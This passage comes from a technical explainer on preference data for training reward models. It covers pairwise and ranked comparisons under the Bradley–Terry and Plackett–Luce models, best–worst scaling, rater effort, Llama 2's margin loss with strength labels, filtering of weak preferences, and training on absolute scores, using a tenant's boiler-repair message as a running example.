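| B over D | 4.4 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.012 |
| A over D | 5.1 | 99% | 0.95 | 0.006 |

The two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. One rater can show that a usable message beats a response that breaks off. But if 100 raters compare A with D, all of them will more likely than not pick A, and they would also do so if the gap were 10 instead of 5.1, so a unanimous result can't distinguish the two gaps. If 100 raters compare A with B, the developer can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.2.

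A ranking helps with distant pairs because it places other responses between the two. In log-odds, the gap from A to D is the sum of the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to D. With 100 choices on each of these three steps, the standard error of the total gap is roughly 0.5, compared with 0.7 for 300 direct choices between A and D. This works only if the odds multiply across steps, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

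### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every response still available. For the order A, B, C, D,

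P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(C) / (e^r(C) + e^r(D)).

With the boiler scores, the rater picks A first with probability 64%, then B with 87%, then C with 92%, so the probability of the whole order is the product, about 51%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that only the differences between scores matter here too.

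The model follows from the same account of a noisy rater as Bradley–Terry, except that the rater forms one impression of each response in the list and sorts the responses by these impressions. The pairs in a ranking are therefore not independent. If a rater happens to like B more than usual, B moves up against A, C and D at once. The six pairs in a ranking of four come from four impressions, whereas six raters who each judged one pair would form twelve.

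Suppose four responses are equally good. The Plackett–Luce model gives each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 1/24. Treating the six pairs as independent coin tosses gives each ranking a probability of 1/64, so the 24 rankings total only 24/64. The remaining 40/64 goes to combinations of pairwise results that contain cycles, which are impossible in a single ranking.

The pairs in a ranking overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of independent choices. For equally good responses under Plackett–Luce, a ranking of K has the same Fisher information as 2 × (K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) independent pairwise choices. That is 3.8 choices for a ranking of four, which contains 6 pairs, and 12.3 for a ranking of nine, which contains 36. If a developer fits scores to all 36 pairs as though they were independent, the calculated variance of those scores will be 3.3 times too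 small.

Splitting rankings into pairs affects the scores themselves much less. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings with fitting the full Plackett–Luce model. They proved that both recover the right scores given enough data, if raters rank as the model assumes. Splitting works because the order of any two responses in a Plackett–Luce ranking, taken on their own, follows the Bradley–Terry model.

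With a lot of data, fitting the full model is more precise than the split method. For equally good responses, the split method's variance is, according to the formulas, about 6% larger for rankings of four and 14% larger for rankings of nine, so OpenAI could have made up the difference by collecting 6% to 14% more rankings. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found that the full model had the smaller error, and that its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

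Zhu and colleagues' proofs cover a simpler reward model than the one OpenAI trained. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, whereas training a real reward model changes the features too. The guarantee for the method that splits rankings into pairs improves with more rankings but not with longer ones. The guarantee for the full model gets worse with longer rankings, which they attribute to a loose proof.

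Zhu and colleagues also describe a case with four possible responses, some of them rare in the data, where an assistant that always gives the highest-scoring response can keep choosing badly however many comparisons the developer collects. They recommend lowering the scores of rare responses because those scores are unreliable, and they note that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting away from the starting model has a similar effect.

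Plackett–Luce assumes that raters choose from the top down and take the same care at every step. Someone dragging responses into slots may instead put the obvious failure in the bottom slot and leave the middle ones until the end, when they are tired. Applying the formula from worst to best also changes the result slightly, giving the boiler order a probability of 50% instead of 51%.

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that the Plackett–Luce model has the same form as the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to study survival. In Cox's model, the chance that a particular patient is the next to die is that patient's hazard divided by the total hazard of everyone still alive. Plackett–Luce uses the same formula for the chance that a particular response is ranked next among those not yet ranked. Nagpal hopes that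 researchers will use this connection to build better models of preference. Survival statisticians already have methods for tied deaths and for patients who outlive the study, which correspond to tied and unranked responses.

Rankings can also show how raters disagree. In the speech example, where pairwise choices formed a cycle, complete rankings from several raters would show only three orders, which suggests three readings of the prompt. Neither training method uses the disagreement, because splitting the rankings into pairs brings back the cycle, and Plackett–Luce fits one score per response, so it gives X, Y and Z equal scores. To use this information, the developer would need several raters to rank responses to the same prompt and a model that allows for groups of raters.

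### Best–worst scaling

A rater can save effort by not ranking the middle responses. In best–worst scaling, which Louviere introduced in 1991, the rater sees a few items, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives an example with four items, A to D, where choosing A as best and D as worst settles the order of every pair except B and C. For the boiler prompt, the unsettled pair would be the overlong message and the explanation of boiler pressure.

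Picking only the best and worst of four responses allows 12 possible answers, or 3.6 bits, one fewer than a full ranking. This shortcut is much less attractive for longer lists. With nine responses, the best and worst settle only 15 of the 36 pairs and provide 6.2 of the 18.5 bits in a full ranking.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method by asking crowdworkers how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, 10 workers picked the most positive and most negative terms in each of 6,414 sets of four. Each term appeared in eight sets, and its score was the share of its appearances in which workers picked it as most positive minus the share in which they picked it as most negative. Both versions used the same total number of judgments.

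They then split the judgments at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half separately, and measured how well the two orders matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for harder items, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about three judgments per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

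This comparison counts a judgment of four terms as equal to a rating of one. With three judgments per term, raters do twelve readings for each term, compared with ten for the ratings. The difference hardly matters for phrases of two or three words, but with AI responses a page long, the extra reading could cancel the saving. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that measuring raters' effort was beyond the scope of their study.

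Their scores also depend on each term appearing in several sets and on all terms sharing one scale, which responses to different prompts don't. With four responses to one prompt, counting gives A a score of 1, D a score of −1, and B and C both 0. A developer can still train a reward model on the five settled pairs, which are all but B and C.

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that repeated rounds of best–worst scaling produced robust, fine-grained rankings but cost too much for large tasks, even with short texts. They used those rankings as a standard for testing cheaper ways of scoring.

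### What longer lists cost the rater

If reading takes most of a rater's time, ranking is efficient because a rater can read each response carefully once and then compare it with many others. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) supports this premise. Raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult request, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked. The researchers think marking added little time because raters already had to read closely to choose. At that pace, ranking nine such responses would take about half an hour, even without extra time for sorting them.

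Short items are much faster to rank. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), people took an average of 30 seconds to rank a set of four expressions. Ranking 60 expressions took 326 such sets, or 2.5 to 3 hours of work at one vote per set.

Evidence from machine translation is less favourable to ranking. Judges in the annual WMT evaluation used to rank five translations at a time. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that ranking took about eight hours per translation system, compared with 2.5 hours to score 500 translations one by one. The two methods gave highly correlated results, and she raised the possibility of using scores alone.

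Workers' rankings also typically become less accurate when they compare many items at once, according to *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016). Zhu and colleagues cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven options, fewer than InstructGPT's longest lists contained.

A good interface may help people compare groups of responses. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small study in which expert users gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one that showed pairs and one that let them compare groups interactively. With the group tool, users recorded more preferences and got 10.8% of them wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The group tool also led to better-trained systems in seven of ten sessions. A difference of two percentage points in so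 small a study is weak evidence, but it suggests that comparing groups need not make people less accurate.

None of these studies had the same raters judge AI responses in sets of two, four and nine, so the best length for a ranking remains uncertain. Simulations don't answer this question either. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) counts ranking a group of texts as one call, the same as a single pairwise choice, although a longer list gives a human rater more to read.

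### More responses or more prompts?

If a rater has time to read 36 responses, the developer can use that time on many prompts with two responses each or on a few prompts with long rankings.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts covered | Pairs | Most bits | Worth in independent choices, if responses are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 54 | 41 | 34.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 144 | 74 | 49.4 |

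For the same amount of reading, rankings of nine give 2.7 times as much information as separate pairs (last column). The rater also doesn't have to work out what 18 different users wanted.

However, these figures count only the noise in comparing responses, not mistakes in reading the prompt. A rater who ranks nine responses to the boiler prompt decides once what the tenant wants. If the rater wrongly assumes a legal dispute, that mistake can affect all 36 pairs, and the loss function cannot detect it. With eighteen pairs on eighteen prompts, the rater guesses separately for each prompt, so one wrong guess affects only one pair. This difference matters most for unclear prompts, and InstructGPT's raters marked about 8% of the prompts for its reward model as ambiguous.

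Covering more prompts also trains the reward model on more kinds of request. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, a family of openly released language models, gives maximizing prompt diversity as the main reason for using choices between two responses.

Whether ranking or pairs work better depends partly on how hard prompts are to get. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers with real needs, and OpenAI took no more than 200 from any one user. To have raters read the same number of responses in pairs, it would have needed between 66,000 and 149,000 prompts instead of 33,000. When raters write the prompts themselves, as they did for Anthropic's data and for Llama 2, a new prompt takes them only a little time, and pairs make more sense.

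A developer can also generate many responses to a prompt and ask for a comparison of only two. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing that pair. Choosing by Fisher information favours pairs with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues' theory also favours pairs that differ in ways the earlier data covered poorly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a language model as the judge, so its experiments don't show whether human raters would give reliable verdicts on pairs chosen to be hard.

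### Rankings since 2025

Ranking becomes more attractive when an AI model judges the responses instead of a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a model that can interpret images ranks segments of a simulated agent's behaviour, and the researchers train a reward model on the rankings with the Plackett–Luce likelihood. They collect only one new attempt at the task per round because they hope to use the method on physical robots, whose early attempts can be dangerous. For language models, *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) also proposes training on ranked choices instead of pairs.

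*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett–Luce reward model to rankings of responses, using features based on written rubrics. The model scores each response with a weighted sum of these features, and Zhu and colleagues' proofs cover this kind of reward model. For two of the three model families tested, its rankings agreed with those of standard reward models about as closely as the standard models agreed with one another. According to the paper, closer agreement need not mean better alignment, because models trained on preferences can reward flattery.

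Human rankings can also be used to test reward models. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts work in twos to discuss five edited versions of an image and agree on a ranking in tiers. They might put image 3 at the top, images 1 and 2 tied below it, and images 4 and 5 tied at the bottom. This ranking gives eight pairs for comparison, because the researchers exclude the two pairs of tied images. The researchers trained their reward model on scores from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and used the human rankings only to check it.

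The experts ranked the images on how well they followed the instruction, whether the rest of the image stayed the same, and overall quality. The instruction rankings gave 944 pairs and the overall quality rankings gave 1,238. If the experts ranked the same sets of images on both, the lower count means they tied more images on following the instruction. Some of the differences in an overall ranking would then come from qualities the user didn't mention in the instruction.

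## What does it add to ask how much better one response is?

Labels for strength of preference can show how much better one response is than another, which rankings leave out. Anthropic collected such labels but trained its reward models without them. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model on labels of this kind, which made it slightly more accurate and pushed its scores further apart.

### Llama 2's four labels

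Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, required each rater to write a prompt, pick one of two responses to it, and say whether that response was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". To make the responses differ, the team drew them from two versions of the model and varied the randomness of word choice. Raters judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. Over 14 weekly batches the raters made 1,418,091 comparisons, with 5,561 in the first batch and 249,356 in the last.

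The label "negligibly better / unsure" can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the rater can't tell which is better. Two messages to the landlord that differ by a comma would get this label. So might a finished speech and an outline, if the rater thinks one is far better for the user but doesn't know which. The reward model should learn from the two messages that their scores are close. The rater is unsure about the speech and the outline because the prompt is ambiguous, but the record doesn't show this.

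Touvron and colleagues also report that this label's share rose dramatically over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" fell. They attribute this to the models improving, since it is hard to choose between two good responses. Over the same period, Meta moved raters from simple prompts to more complex ones, so the change may have more than one cause.

### The margin loss

Llama 2's helpfulness reward model used the labels through a margin, a number m that depends on the label:

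−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

With m = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry loss. With m = 1, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores when m = 0. The gap has to grow to 2 before the loss falls to 0.31, which a gap of 1 gives when m = 0. Training therefore pushes scores further apart when the rater's preference was stronger.

Meta tested two sets of margins against using no margin. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose.

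| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

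Both sets of margins raised accuracy by about half a point overall, and by 1.3 to 1.6 points on the "significantly better" pairs. The large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the near-equal pairs. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, so the helpfulness test set had at most 14,000 pairs, and the standard error of an accuracy near 63% on that many pairs is about 0.4 points. All three models scored the same pairs, so the differences between them are more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to separate 63.0% from 62.9%.

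Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the assistant. But if the overall accuracy weights every pair equally, at most a third of the test pairs had the label for the strongest preference, and that label was becoming rarer.

The margin had a larger effect on the scores. Histograms for the test set show that it pushed them towards the extremes, splitting them into two clusters, and that the larger margin pushed them further. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the two methods they used to train the assistant, can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. They suggest further work on calibration.

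### What a margin does to the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B. Without a margin, the gap that fits best is log(73/27) = 0.99, and σ(0.99) returns the 73%. Now suppose that every verdict, whichever response it favours, carries a margin of 1. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is

−0.73 log σ(d − 1) − 0.27 log σ(−d − 1).

The loss is lowest where the pull towards a wider gap balances the pull towards a narrower one:

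0.73 σ(1 − d) = 0.27 σ(1 + d).

The solution is d ≈ 1.64. Treating this fitted gap as a Bradley–Terry score gives a prediction that σ(1.64) ≈ 84% of raters pick A, but only 73% do. A margin of 1/3 gives a gap of 1.17 and a prediction of 76%, and a margin of 3 gives a gap of 3.54 and a prediction of 97%. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero whatever the margin.

The developer can't undo this by dividing every score by a constant, because the stretch is uneven. With a margin of 1, very small gaps grow by up to 86%, while the gap for a pair that 99 raters in 100 agree on grows by only 22%. The order of two responses stays the same, so the stretch doesn't affect a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several attempts at one prompt. In reinforcement learning, however, stretched scores weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they weaken it more for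 some pairs than others.

The calculation assumes that wins for A and wins for B carry the same margin, but raters who go against the majority may well hold milder preferences. If the 73 in the majority say "significantly better" and the 27 in the minority say "slightly better", the small margins give a gap of 1.72. If the labels are the other way round, the gap is 1.05, close to the plain Bradley–Terry value. If raters split evenly, but those who choose A say "significantly better" and those who choose B say "slightly better", A leads by 1/3, half the difference between the two margins. A developer may want A to lead in that case, because strong preferences then count for more. But the gap then reflects both how often raters choose A and how strong their preferences are, so it no longer gives the chance that a rater picks A.

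### Size, confidence or habit?

A strength label can reflect how much better A would serve the tenant than B. It can also reflect how confident the rater is. If two messages to the landlord are identical except that one misspells "boiler", nearly every rater will confidently pick the correct one, even though the difference is tiny. A Bradley–Terry model gives such a pair a large gap, whereas a label based on the size of the difference would give it a small one. The label may also reflect the rater's habits, since some people rarely use the ends of any scale and others use them freely.

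The evidence that labels reflect how much better one response is comes from a dataset made for Nvidia and described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five raters judged each pair of responses. Each rater first scored both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose between them and labelled the winner "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers, but raters could say that neither response was valid.

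The raters' combined preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. The scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of the strongest preferences and by one point in 58.0% of the slight ones. However, each rater scored both responses just before choosing a label, so anyone who wanted to be consistent could work out the label from the scores. Combining several raters' answers also hides individual habits. The correlation therefore shows that raters treat the label as a rough difference between scores when they have just given the scores. It is weaker evidence about Llama 2's raters, who compared the responses without scoring them first.

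A rater who is sure of a choice should make it again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested this while studying whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. People judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

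| First verdict | Preferred the same response three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the direction we would expect if the labels reflect confidence, but the study is very small. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84% for "much better" and from 41% to 75% for "slightly better". If both labels were equally repeatable, a difference this large would still occur about one time in six. It would occur more often if the ten people differ in how consistent they are, because the 75 verdicts would then not be independent. The 58.6% rate for "slightly better" is still above chance, which is below 50% because the scale allowed ties. About 18% of verdicts in the main study were ties, and someone answering at random with that many ties would choose the same side again only about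 41% of the time.

About one in four strong preferences was not repeated three days later, even though the participants were judging answers to their own questions. The instability therefore did not come from guessing what a stranger meant, although some participants' needs may have faded in that time. The researchers had also used a language model to select pairs whose responses differed substantially, so verdicts on ordinary pairs might be even less stable.

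The effect of raters' habits in using the labels is harder to isolate. On Nvidia's raw labels, raters' agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Weighted kappa penalises a clash between "A much better" and "B much better" far more than one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better". Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get raters to agree on both which response is better and by how much. But we can't tell from kappa how much of the disagreement is habit, because it falls both when raters choose the same response but use the labels differently and when they disagree about which response is better. A developer could find out by having all raters label a shared set of pairs and comparing how often each one uses the strongest labels.

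### Weights and thresholds

The margin is only one way to use strength. Wang and colleagues move the number outside the logarithm:

−m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as putting a strongly preferred pair into the data three times. If every verdict on a pair carries the same label, the weights cancel and the best-fitting gap is the Bradley–Terry one, so 73 choices out of 100 still give 0.99.

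The two losses differ most when a majority slightly prefers one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. In the earlier example, 60% of tenants slightly preferred A, while the 40% in a legal dispute badly needed B. Plain choices put A ahead by 0.41, although B was better on average. If the 60 raters who choose A say "slightly better" and the 40 who choose B use the strongest label, the small margins still put A ahead by 0.26, and the large ones by 0.40. The weights put B ahead by 0.69, because A's total weight is 60 × 1 = 60 and B's is 40 × 3 = 120.

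The margin does worse here because of how it enters the formula. When two responses have equal scores, a preference pushes the scores apart with force σ(m), which is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and always below 1. The strongest preference therefore counts for less than twice as much as an unsure one. A weight has no such limit, but someone has to choose it, and nothing in the raters' answers shows that a strong preference is worth exactly three slight ones, or that one rater's "much better" means the same as another's.

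Wang and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy was 91.5% with both the plain loss and the margin, and 92.7% with the weights. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin and 93.7% with the weights. The weights scored highest both times, about a point above the plain loss. Some differences were larger within categories. In models trained from scratch, the margin scored 4.1 points higher than the plain loss on safety questions and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher score, so it can't detect stretched scores.

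Another approach treats the labels as ordered categories. This model uses several thresholds, where Rao and Kupper's model of ties uses one, to divide the rater's noisy impression of the gap into labels. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the label the rater used. As an invented example, suppose the true gap between A and B is 0.7, and raters say "slightly better" when their impression passes 0.5, "better" when it passes 1.5 and "significantly better" when it passes 3. For 1,000 raters, the model predicts the following.

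| Label | Pick A | Pick B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 118 | 100 | 54% |
| Slightly better | 240 | 132 | 65% |
| Better | 219 | 76 | 74% |
| Significantly better | 91 | 24 | 79% |
| All | 668 | 332 | 67% |

All 1,000 raters see the same two responses, so their labels differ only because of noise, yet the stronger labels favour A more often than the weaker ones do. This resembles the pattern in Llama 2's results, where the reward model was most accurate on "significantly better" pairs and close to chance on "negligibly better / unsure" ones. That pattern is weak evidence that the labels measure how different the responses are, because noise alone would produce it, as would real differences between pairs.

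If the thresholds are right and all raters share them, the labels add information. For A against B, a labelled choice has a Fisher information of 0.32 about the gap, compared with 0.22 for a plain choice, so adding labels gives as much information as collecting about 46% more plain choices. For A against D, the response that breaks off, the Fisher information rises from 0.006 to about 0.10, sixteen times as much. Strength labels help most with lopsided pairs like this one, because almost all raters facing a very large gap will use the strongest label.

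A model with shared thresholds requires raters to use the labels in the same way. If one rater says "significantly better" at an impression of 1 and another only at 4, the model will misinterpret both. A developer who records which rater gave each verdict can fit separate thresholds for each person, so the model can correct for their habits. The separation also assumes that the noise is the same for all pairs. An ambiguous prompt violates this assumption, because raters who read it differently may all choose "significantly better" but disagree about which response deserves it.

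### Throwing away weak preferences

Most developers who publish their methods make less use of preference strength than any of these losses does. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce the data to a chosen and a rejected response, and margins have not become standard. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is plausible, since many choices without strength labels can show how large the gaps between responses are, which a few labelled choices could only suggest. Nvidia continued to weight the loss by strength in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) because of the earlier comparison.

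The leading companies' current practices are mostly unknown. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found little detail on how developers filter preference data, and recent documents did not disclose how the companies had collected human feedback.

Strength labels can also be used to decide which pairs to discard. For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs with similar responses. The Llama 3 paper describes this as following Llama 2, although the Llama 2 paper reports training its helpfulness model on all of Meta's helpfulness data. Based on the small retest, the memory study trained its own reward model only on the "much better" verdicts, 291 out of 673 choices. The model's reported accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies only to pairs where people judged one response much better.

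Discarding weak verdicts removes evidence that two responses are close. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for noisy verdicts, and it uses splits such as 54–46 to estimate small gaps. The argument for discarding weak verdicts is that each gives little information about which response is better. With only one verdict per pair, a large reward model can memorise the winner of what was nearly a coin toss. The next table shows the results of fitting the 1,000 verdicts above, where the true gap is 0.70, in several ways.

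| Treatment of the labels | Fitted gap | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength, keep all verdicts | 0.70 | 67% |
| Ordered categories with the right thresholds | 0.70 | 67% |
| Small margins | 0.94 | 72% |
| Large margins | 1.63 | 84% |
| Weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Drop "negligibly better / unsure" | 0.86 | 70% |
| Drop "slightly better" as well | 1.13 | 76% |
| Keep only "significantly better" | 1.33 | 79% |

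Each round of discarding makes A look more dominant than it is. Using several raters per pair can make the bias worse. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero, for example when two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. If each rater has a two-thirds chance of picking A and always says "slightly better", all three agree on A in 8 of 27 pairs on average and on B in 1 of 27. In the other 18 they split, the average rounds to zero, and the pairs are dropped. A then wins eight of every nine remaining pairs, and the fitted gap is 2.08 instead of 0.69.

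The same filtering raised the weighted kappa to 0.878. Because the filter selected for agreement, the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. The researchers also dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest verdicts were more than two steps apart. Careless raters produce such pairs, but so do prompts that people read in different ways. In the speech example, raters with different readings would give opposite strong verdicts, and the filter would remove the pair. The reward model would then learn nothing about prompts where the user's intent is unclear.

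Discarding weaker preferences also changes how much each rater's judgments count. If one rater says "significantly better" in 60% of comparisons and another in 15%, and both judge the same number, a dataset that keeps only that label will contain four times as many choices from the first rater. Weighting preferences by strength has a similar but smaller effect.

Pairs of nearly equal responses are also the ones a developer needs late in training. Llama 2's raters found its responses harder to tell apart as the model improved, and responses from a single model to the same prompt are usually even harder to distinguish. A reward model trained only on obvious differences has to score these pairs with little training on similar ones.

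Whether weak preferences help depends on the training method. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. They split a dataset of response pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' scores and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Smaller gaps produced worse assistants. When the two responses are nearly equal, the method can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

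They trained on the clear pairs first, then, instead of discarding the close pairs, had the assistant imitate the preferred response from each one. This beat direct preference optimisation on all three of their tests. The result is limited evidence about human strength labels, because language models supplied the scores and other language models judged the results. Imitation also ignores the rejected response, so the gain shows that the preferred response in a close pair is a good example to copy, but the rejected one, which scored almost as high, might have served nearly as well.

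## What can a score for a single response say that a comparison cannot?

Scoring each response separately can show that both responses in a pair failed the user. In the boiler example, the tenant wanted a message for the landlord, and neither C nor D contains one. C explains why boilers lose pressure, and D breaks off. A rater comparing them can pick one or, if the interface allows it, call a tie. Almost everyone picks C, and in the data that choice looks the same as a choice of A over B, where either response would have helped. Separate scores show the difference, because A gets 7, B 5, C 2 and D 1. A pass/fail flag also shows it, because A and B pass while C and D fail.

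### When both responses fail

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap between two scores, so it would fit the choices between C and D just as well if both responses were excellent.

This matters when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several attempts, because the best attempt may still be useless. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, counted how often the picked response was unacceptable. The count more than doubled as the number of attempts rose from 1 to 32, presumably because more attempts give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one.

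Some comparison interfaces let raters reject both responses. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, has separate buttons for "both are bad" and for a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Together these roughly match the 35% of votes that Bakshi and colleagues counted as ties, so their figure probably includes both kinds. If it does, their model treats two bad responses the same as two good ones.

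Nvidia's raters could also reject both responses, but Wang and colleagues left those judgments out when they trained their reward models.

Rho and Lee train on such rejections instead. They treat rejecting everything as one more option, with a score fixed at zero. The rater's impression of each option has the same Gumbel noise as in the Bradley–Terry model, so for two responses

P(pick A) = e^r(A) / (1 + e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

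where the 1 stands for rejecting both. A positive score now means that raters would more often accept the response than reject it, if it were the only one on offer. Suppose the four boiler scores are on this scale. Of 100 raters who see C and D, about 34 would pick C, 3 would pick D and 63 would reject both. Only about 8 in 100 would reject both A and B.

The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect it to be higher for a factual question than for a creative request, where small errors matter less. A score of zero therefore means "good enough for this prompt", and responses to different prompts can have the same score but differ in quality.

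Developers must also keep the rejections in their true proportion, even when rejections outnumber the choices of any one response. Rho and Lee show that discarding some of them shifts the scores. Discarding half adds log 2, or 0.69, to every score, which would move C from −0.6 to 0.09 and make it look acceptable.

A developer still learns less from a rejection option than from a flag on each response. When a rater picks A over B, the developer learns that A is acceptable but not whether B is. Two flags would show whether each response is acceptable.

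### InstructGPT's scores and flags

InstructGPT's raters gave each response a score from 1 to 7 before ranking the set. Ouyang and colleagues also list eleven yes-or-no questions. The most direct judgment of intent among them is whether the response "fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and the answer would be yes for both C and D.

The researchers used the scores and flags to compare finished models, not to train the reward model. According to the flags, InstructGPT missed the task less often than GPT-3, the model it started from, and its responses were more often appropriate for a customer assistant. It also more often followed explicit limits, such as a maximum length. When the answer should have come only from supplied text, it made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the other flags came up too rarely to show a difference between the models.

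OpenAI used 1-to-7 scores to compare InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks. Those versions scored about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and below a model trained only on example answers. When hiring raters, OpenAI also scored applicants' answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. A cut-off needs an absolute score because the best of several applicants may still be unsuitable.

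OpenAI stopped asking raters to flag responses as "potentially harmful" because this required too much speculation about how someone would use them. A flag for a missed task can have the same problem when the prompt is unclear, since the rater has to guess what the user wanted.

Before the final training stage, OpenAI shifted the reward so that answers written by raters averaged zero. A score of zero therefore roughly represents the quality of a rater's answer, but only on average across prompts. The shift is the same for every prompt, whereas adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. A response that scores zero on the boiler prompt may therefore be better or worse than what a rater would have written.

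### Training a model on scores

The simplest method is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the score itself. The developer first normalises the scores, for example by mapping 1–7 onto 0–1, so that A's 7 becomes 1, B's 5 becomes 0.67, C's 2 becomes 0.17 and D's 1 becomes 0. The loss for one response is

(r − s)²,

where r is the model's prediction and s is the normalised score. If the model predicts 0.5 for C, the loss pushes the prediction down, whether or not the rater has seen any other response.

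When raters disagree, the prediction that minimises this loss is the average of their scores. Scores can therefore show which response is worth more on average, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved comparisons can't always do. In the earlier example, where some tenants were reporting an ordinary repair and others were in a dispute, choices put A first although B was worth more on average. If raters scored each response by its worth to them, regression would learn the averages and put B first. This only works if a 9 from one rater means the same as a 9 from another.

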